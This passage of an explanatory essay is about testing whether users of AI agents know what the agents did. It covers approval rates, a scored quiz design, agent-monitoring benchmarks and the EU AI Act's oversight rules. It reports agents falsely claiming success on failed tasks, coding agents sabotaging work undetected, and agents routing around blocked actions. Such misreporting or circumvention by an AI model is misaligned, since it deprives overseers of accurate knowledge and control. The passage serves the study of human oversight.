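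The reasons for interrupting, which Claude classified in a sample of 500,000 interruptions, are more informative. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that they had followed at least part of the work. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Users can often notice this from how much time has passed, as some of the interviewed developers did.

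### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and concludes that many people approve by reflex. Anthropic published the figure in August to explain why an automated check would replace most requests by default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention. Suppose three of 100 requests should be refused. A user who reads and understands them all will refuse those three and approve the other 97. Someone who reads none and refuses three at random will have the same approval rate, but will probably approve all three bad requests.

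If bad requests are rarer, the two kinds of user are even harder to tell apart. With one bad request in a thousand, a perfectly attentive user approves 99.9% and a user who always taps "allow" approves 100%. An attentive user may also have set strict limits beforehand, so the agent seldom asks for anything objectionable. The designer approved the one request she received, so her approval rate is 100% whether or not she understood the rule.

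The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't agree to everything. This makes it more likely that they give individual requests less attention than plans, but it isn't proof. People may reject a plan because they have thought of something to add, while most requests are for routine commands that they have good reason to allow. The 39% also doesn't show that they understood the plans they accepted.

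The 97% also leaves out people who have stopped seeing requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. The best evidence of inattention is an experiment in the same article. Only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a planted dangerous command, and refusals were less common late in long sessions. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users.

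Approval records will become less useful as automatic checks spread. In auto mode, most actions go ahead without a request, so there is no human decision to record. If the check blocks an action, Claude usually finds another way or asks the user. Users who are never asked may not learn that the agent tried something risky, and researchers can't detect that gap from an approval rate.

### Adding one factual question

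Interviews are good for learning why people look at some things and skip others, but usage records are better for measuring how often they step in, since people don't always describe their own habits accurately. Neither shows whether users' beliefs about the agent's work are true.

Even one factual question at the end of a session, checked against what the agent did, would make the records much more informative. A programmer might be asked whether the agent had changed any files outside the project folder. If people who approved everything automatically answered as accurately as people who approved each action, Anthropic's idea that the automatic approvers were actively monitoring would look much stronger. If they did worse, the interruptions would be a poor sign of awareness. The best comparison would be between sessions by the same person on similar work, because experienced users are more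 likely to choose automatic approval and may also know more about programming.

One question per session is enough to compare large groups. If 70% of 1,000 users answered correctly, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. A single question is a much weaker measure of an individual's awareness, because a user might know what will happen to tomorrow's invoice but not that the agent ordered toner. Users may also start preparing for the question, as pilots did when they could predict simulator freezes.

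A wrong answer would also give an interviewer something specific to ask about. If one of the twelve students who did not mention the schedule file had said that OpenClaw created no files, the interviewer could have asked why. The student might not have looked in the folder, or might have assumed that an agent asked for a schedule would display one without saving it.

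## Designing a test of a user's knowledge of an agent

One factual question per session can show how groups of users compare, but measuring what a single user knows takes a longer test. The example here is a test for the designer, whose agent spent an afternoon working in her email, her calendar and an online shop. Nobody has run this test, and her scores are made up to show how the arithmetic works.

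### The closest existing tests

No published study appears to have used SAGAT, the freeze probe developed for pilots, on people who use an agent built on a language model. Researchers still use it with people who supervise robots and drones. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) stopped a robot at three points in a task, whited out the participant's headset display and asked six questions, three about the robot and three about the surroundings. *FleetScape* (2026) froze a drone-fleet exercise and asked pilots, for example, which buildings had drones working on them.

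Studies of agents' users have used parts of the method. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) comes closest. It had people report the major steps of a finished agent run and the tools the agent had used, and scored these reports for precision (how much of what people reported was right) and recall (how much of what happened they reported). It also asked set questions about how the agent had done the task, and had people rate their own understanding. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people explained aloud what an agent had done and why, and the researchers noted whether the explanations gave a reason for a change or named a particular cell. *MemoSync* (2026) combined a questionnaire about an agent's memory with system logs of what the memory held.

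Other researchers only ask users how aware they feel. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers a dashboard for running several coding agents at once. The developers finished tasks at a 63% higher rate and reported better situation awareness, but they did not feel significantly more in control. The researchers did not quiz them on what each agent had done, so the dashboard may have improved their knowledge or only their confidence.

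### Taking the answers from the mail program, the calendar and the shop

The tester first needs the right answers. The agent's own report is the easiest source, but it is unreliable. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, ran a computer-use agent on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that scores the work independently of what the agent claims. The agent fully solved 290 tasks. In 64 of the 71 failures, it claimed success, and in 61 of those it acknowledged no obstacle. Six of the other failures ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one, so the agent never declared a failure itself.

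The agent claimed success 331 times and was right 267 times, or 81%. A tester who relied on those claims would have a wrong answer key for about one claimed success in five, and would mark down users who had checked the work and seen that it wasn't done. These figures come from one agent on one benchmark. On the same tasks, only 45% of a smaller agent's claims of success were correct.

The agent's working notes were sometimes more accurate than its final claim. In one failed run, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported the task as done. But 45% of the successful runs also contained remarks about changing course or being stuck, so a tester can use such remarks to decide where to look but needs other evidence to establish what happened.

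For the designer, the tester would copy the relevant settings and records at one o'clock and again at five, including her mail rules, sent messages, calendar entries, shop orders and the agent's permissions. Comparing the copies shows what changed, but not who changed it. The agent works through her accounts, so the calendar may list her as the person who moved the appointment even if the agent did it. To identify who made each change, the tester can match its time to the agent software's log of tool calls. If the log contains a toner order but the shop has none, the tester would rely on the shop's record, because it is better evidence of whether the order exists.

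The shop may dispatch the toner at any time, so the tester has to check the order page when asking the user whether she can still cancel the order. To check the user's answers about what the agent could do, the tester can read the permission settings, then ask the agent to buy something from a test account and see whether it stops to ask for consent.

### Choosing which actions deserve a question

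A tester faced with forty actions might ask a language model to pick the important ones. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* tests this ability with its benchmark, AgentMonBench. One part uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The researchers cut each session off just before the objection and had eight models name the decision that most needed the user's confirmation. Two other models graded the answers, giving 1 for identifying the right decision and its consequences, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a different decision.

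The best average was 0.52 for a model given the log reorganised into a graph of linked evidence, and 0.51 for a model given an ordinary log. Because of the half marks, an average of 0.52 could mean that the model fully identified about half the decisions or partly identified nearly all of them.

Models also raise false alarms. In another test, three models judged 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that didn't. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the first group but also 84% of the second, while GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%. A tester who used Luna would get questions about most of the sessions that didn't need them, and one who used GLM-5.3 would miss nearly half of the sessions that did.

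The 100 decisions in the part of the benchmark built from real sessions all come from sessions in which the user noticed something and objected. This is another limit, and it matters more here because a test of awareness most needs to cover the decisions that nobody noticed, which leave no objection. So a person should choose the questions, perhaps checking a model's list for anything they overlooked.

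The benchmark's criteria are still useful to that person. It labels a decision "must disclose" if it breaks an explicit instruction, changes what the task means, risks substantial rework or would probably have changed the user's choice. "Worth disclosing" covers lower-risk choices that are easier to revise. The forwarding rule belongs under "must disclose" because it goes well beyond today's inbox. Other cases are less clear, and human reviewers changed a model's draft label in 25 of the 100 sessions.

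The designer's agent made three lasting changes, and there are four kinds of fact to know about each, which gives twelve questions.

| | What the agent did | How things stand | What it may do | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Which day did it choose? | Has the client accepted? | Can it move another appointment without asking you? | Who will reply if the client objects? |
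| Toner | Which cartridges did it order? | Can you still cancel? | Can it place another order without asking you? | Will the shop send more next month? |
| Invoices | What did it set up? | Has it sent your accountant anything yet? | Can it set up another rule without asking you? | An invoice arrives tomorrow. Where does it go? |

Each question has four options, and the wrong ones should be mistakes a reasonable person could make after reading the summary. For the question about tomorrow's invoice, the wrong options might be that the invoice stays in the inbox, that it waits until the agent next runs, or that the agent asks her first. A language model can draft such options, as one did for Balepur and colleagues, but a person should check them against the settings.

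The order matters because the question about "another rule" reveals that one already exists. The tester should therefore begin with an open request, "List everything the agent changed this afternoon." The tester then gives her a list of twenty actions, ten real and ten invented, to accept or reject. The twelve questions come last, and she can't go back to change earlier answers.

### When to ask, and whether she may look things up

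Questions asked at three o'clock, while the agent is still working, measure how closely someone is following it. They would be of little use for the designer, who isn't trying to follow it closely, and would better suit someone who is supposed to be supervising, such as a developer running several agents. In interviews by Long and colleagues, developers described missing the moment when an agent stalled or needed an answer, and losing track of which session was working on which feature.

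The main test is most useful at five, after she has read the summary, because it then measures what she knows when she decides whether anything needs correcting. To measure how much the summary contributed to that knowledge, the tester can also have some users answer before reading it.

A week later, the toner has arrived and it hardly matters whether she remembers ordering it, but the rule is still forwarding her mail. A delayed test measures whether she still knows about changes that remain in force. It needs new questions, since she may remember the old answers, and a new check of the records, since she or the agent may have changed something. Even with new questions, the first test may affect her results if it prompted her to look at her mail settings. A cleaner design would test half of a group of users at five and the other half only after a week.

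The tester also has to decide whether the user may consult the log and her accounts. A closed test, in which she may not, measures what she would know during a phone call with her client. An open test measures whether she can find the answer and understand it, and the time she takes is also informative, as it is with live queries. Giving the closed test first and then the open one can show what to fix. If she gets the forwarding question wrong and then finds the answer in thirty seconds, the information was available but the summary had not conveyed it. If she reads the rule's settings and still thinks the rule applies only to today's invoices, the wording of the settings is a problem too.

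An open-book question prompts the user to look, so her closed-book answers better indicate whether she would think to open her list of forwarding rules unprompted.

### Predicting an agent that has no fixed plan

The forwarding rule determines what will happen to tomorrow's invoice, but no record shows what the agent will do if she asks it to deal with her inbox again. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* why such behaviour is hard to predict. An agent can revise its steps as it works, so its path isn't fixed at the start. It can also change between sessions, for example after a model update, when it gets access to a new tool, or when its memory changes its priorities.

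Lou and colleagues propose *projection congruence*, the degree to which a person and an AI system expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals. They argue that measuring it requires comparing whole distributions of expected outcomes rather than single predictions. Their paper is conceptual and has no data, and they leave the choice of measure to later research.

One simple method is to have the designer divide 100 points among the possible outcomes to show how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose a client writes to dispute a bill. The designer gives 80 points to the agent asking her before it replies, 10 to it replying without asking, and 10 to it leaving the message alone. The tester then runs the agent 20 times on a copy of her accounts, so that no test emails reach real clients. The agent asks first in 6 runs (30%), replies without asking in 12 (60%), and leaves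 the message alone in 2 (10%).

To score her forecast, the tester takes the smaller of the two percentages for each outcome and adds them up, which gives 30 + 10 + 10 = 50%. A perfect match would score 100%. Another user who gave 50% to asking first, 40% to replying and 10% to leaving the message would score 30 + 40 + 10 = 80%. Both users rated the wrong outcome as most likely, so both would have failed a question with one right answer, although the second user had a much better idea of the risk.

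The test compares the person's expectations with what the agent does, whereas Lou and colleagues' projection congruence compares them with the AI system's expectations. If the designer expects the agent to ask before sending the reply, and the agent would predict the same, their expectations are congruent, but both are wrong if the agent sends the reply without asking.

Twenty runs give only a rough answer. If the agent replies without asking in 12 of them, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The result also applies only to the version and settings tested, so the tester should record both. For these reasons, the forecast is scored separately, and the twelve questions cover future events only when existing settings and orders determine them.

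### Working out the scores

Suppose the designer takes the test at five, after reading the summary and with everything else closed. Asked to list what the agent changed, she writes that it moved an appointment, ordered toner, filed some messages and paid an invoice. The first three are right, so her precision is 75%. She wrongly took "invoices taken care of" to mean that the agent had paid one. She named two of the three lasting changes, so her recall for those is 67%.

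On the list of twenty actions, she recognises 8 of the 10 real ones and accepts 3 of the 10 invented ones. Counting only the 8 would reward people who say yes to everything. Psychologists avoid this with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"), which compares the two rates after converting each to a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(0.8) − z(0.3) = 0.842 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.37

A score of 0 means that someone can't tell real actions from invented ones. The two models that flagged decisions in AgentMonBench show why the correction is needed. Luna flagged 94% of the sessions it should have, but it also flagged most of the others, so it scores only 0.56 by the same formula, compared with 1.09 for GLM-5.3.

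Ten actions of each kind leave the designer's own score very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.6. The score also depends on how plausible the invented actions are, since she could reject "booked a flight to Lisbon" by common sense. "Sent the client a message confirming Thursday" is a better invented action because it is plausible, and if she wrongly believes the agent sent it, she won't write to the client herself.

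Of the twelve questions, she gets 7 right. Some of those may be lucky guesses, and the usual correction subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer when there are four options:

(7 − 5/3) / 12 = 0.44

The correction assumes that a person who doesn't know the answer guesses blindly among the four options. She would then be wrong about three times for every time she is right, so 5 wrong answers suggest about 1.7 lucky guesses. The correction subtracts too much if her wrong answers come from a firm but mistaken belief, since she wasn't guessing, and too little if she could rule out two of the options.

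The tester also gives the questions to a comparison person, who has read the agent's summary but has never seen the designer's accounts. This person gets 6 right, for a score of (6 − 6/3) / 12 = 0.33. So a stranger could get most of the designer's score by reading the four phrases in the summary and guessing sensibly. The designer got only one more question right, which could easily be chance. A researcher would need about 50 people in each group to reliably detect a true difference of that size, and more if people within a group differ a lot in what they know.

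Her total also doesn't show how her score varied by topic. Suppose she got three of the four appointment questions right, three of the four on toner and one of the four on invoices. Her corrected score for the invoice questions is (1 − 3/3) / 4 = 0, no better than guessing. A tester who reported only her total of 0.44 would miss this result, which matters most because the invoice change is the only one that could do lasting harm.

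After each answer, she also says how sure she is, from 25% for a pure guess to 100%. Her confidence averages 85%, but she gets 58% right, so she is overconfident by 27 percentage points. The comparison uses the 58% score, not corrected for guessing, because someone who guesses and says "25%" is perfectly calibrated. If she had an 85% chance on each question, she would get 7 or fewer right only about 2% of the time. This assumes that the questions are independent, but a single misunderstanding about the rule could have caused three of her wrong answers.

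Comparing the user's confidence in her right and wrong answers also shows how well she can tell which of her beliefs to check. If she averages 88% confidence when right and 81% when wrong, she has almost no way of telling. A user who was equally overconfident overall but much less sure of her wrong answers would know to check the ones she was least sure of.

### Objections to the test

Asking people questions can change what they watch, as it can with pilots. Stopping a task to ask them is also intrusive, so *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) used self-ratings instead. The designer has no task to interrupt at five o'clock, but if she takes the test every Friday, she will learn to check her forwarding rules on Friday afternoons. Although that habit would benefit her, her scores would no longer describe an ordinary user.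 A researcher can avoid this effect by testing each person only once, or measure it by comparing how often tested and untested users open their settings.

A stronger objection is that the full test could easily take the user a quarter of an hour, and she uses the agent to save time. The test suits a company checking whether its summaries work or a researcher comparing two designs. In daily use, she might reasonably accept one question about a permanent rule and none about folders.

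A clear warning may take less effort than a test and would help some users, but a company that adds one still has to find out whether people take it in. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor had explicitly warned them.

Nobody needs to know everything an agent does, so a test that scored the designer on all forty actions would be a bad one. A good test requires deciding beforehand which facts she needs and how well she needs to know them.

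### How much she needs to know

How much she needs to know depends mainly on how much harm an action could do and how long she can undo it. She can find a misfiled message by searching, so she doesn't need to know where it went. The toner's cost is modest and she can probably return it, so she only needs to be able to look up the order. She can move the appointment back, but only if she knows about it in time to settle the day with her client. She needs to know the most about the rule. She can delete it at any time, but she can't recall what it has already sent, so before it forwards anything she should know what it forwards and that it stays active until she deletes it.

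Her preferences alone shouldn't decide this. She may be happy not to know about the rule, but the client whose private finances reach her accountant has had no say.

A company could set a standard for its product, for example that at least 95% of users who approve a permanent rule understand that it is permanent. If it tests 59 of these users, chosen at random, and all of them answer correctly, it has reasonable evidence that it meets the standard, because the chance of this would be under 5% if the true rate were below 95%. The question would have to be open-ended, because some users who didn't know the answer would guess it if they were given four options. If the product fails, changing it may be a better remedy than teaching users. For example, the agent could make rules that expire at midnight unless the user extends them, so that users would need to know much less.

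Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be proportionate to their risks, autonomy and context of use. The designer's inbox assistant would not normally count as high-risk. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise the Act as expecting overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its outputs, and intervene in, reverse, override or disregard what it does.

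The Act became law in 2024, and Article 14 was originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a company has to check which date currently applies to its kind of system. Article 14 requires makers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, but it sets no test or score. An overseer who can interpret outputs in principle may still not know what an agent did this afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but barely cover whether they realistically can do it at each decision.

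The paper's main argument is that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who let a system do the work get less practice at it, approve more by habit and become worse at noticing mistakes. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which weakens oversight further. Among other remedies, the paper proposes prompts at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", and planted errors called canaries. An employer could respond to a missed canary with a break, a change of task or retraining.

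Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. The designer's test would have both problems if an employer imposed it and kept the scores. It is safer for the company that makes the agent to collect results without names and use them to judge its own summaries.

The evidence for a decline is still indirect. Much of it comes from self-reports, older kinds of automation, and people using chatbots for other work, such as writing essays. So the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines, remains open. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. That is a good reason to expect oversight to be harder, but it doesn't show that the same person gets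 worse at it over time. To find out, researchers could test new users in their first week and again after six months, with fresh questions about comparable work. A second group, taking the test for the first time after six months, would show how much of any change came from having taken it before.
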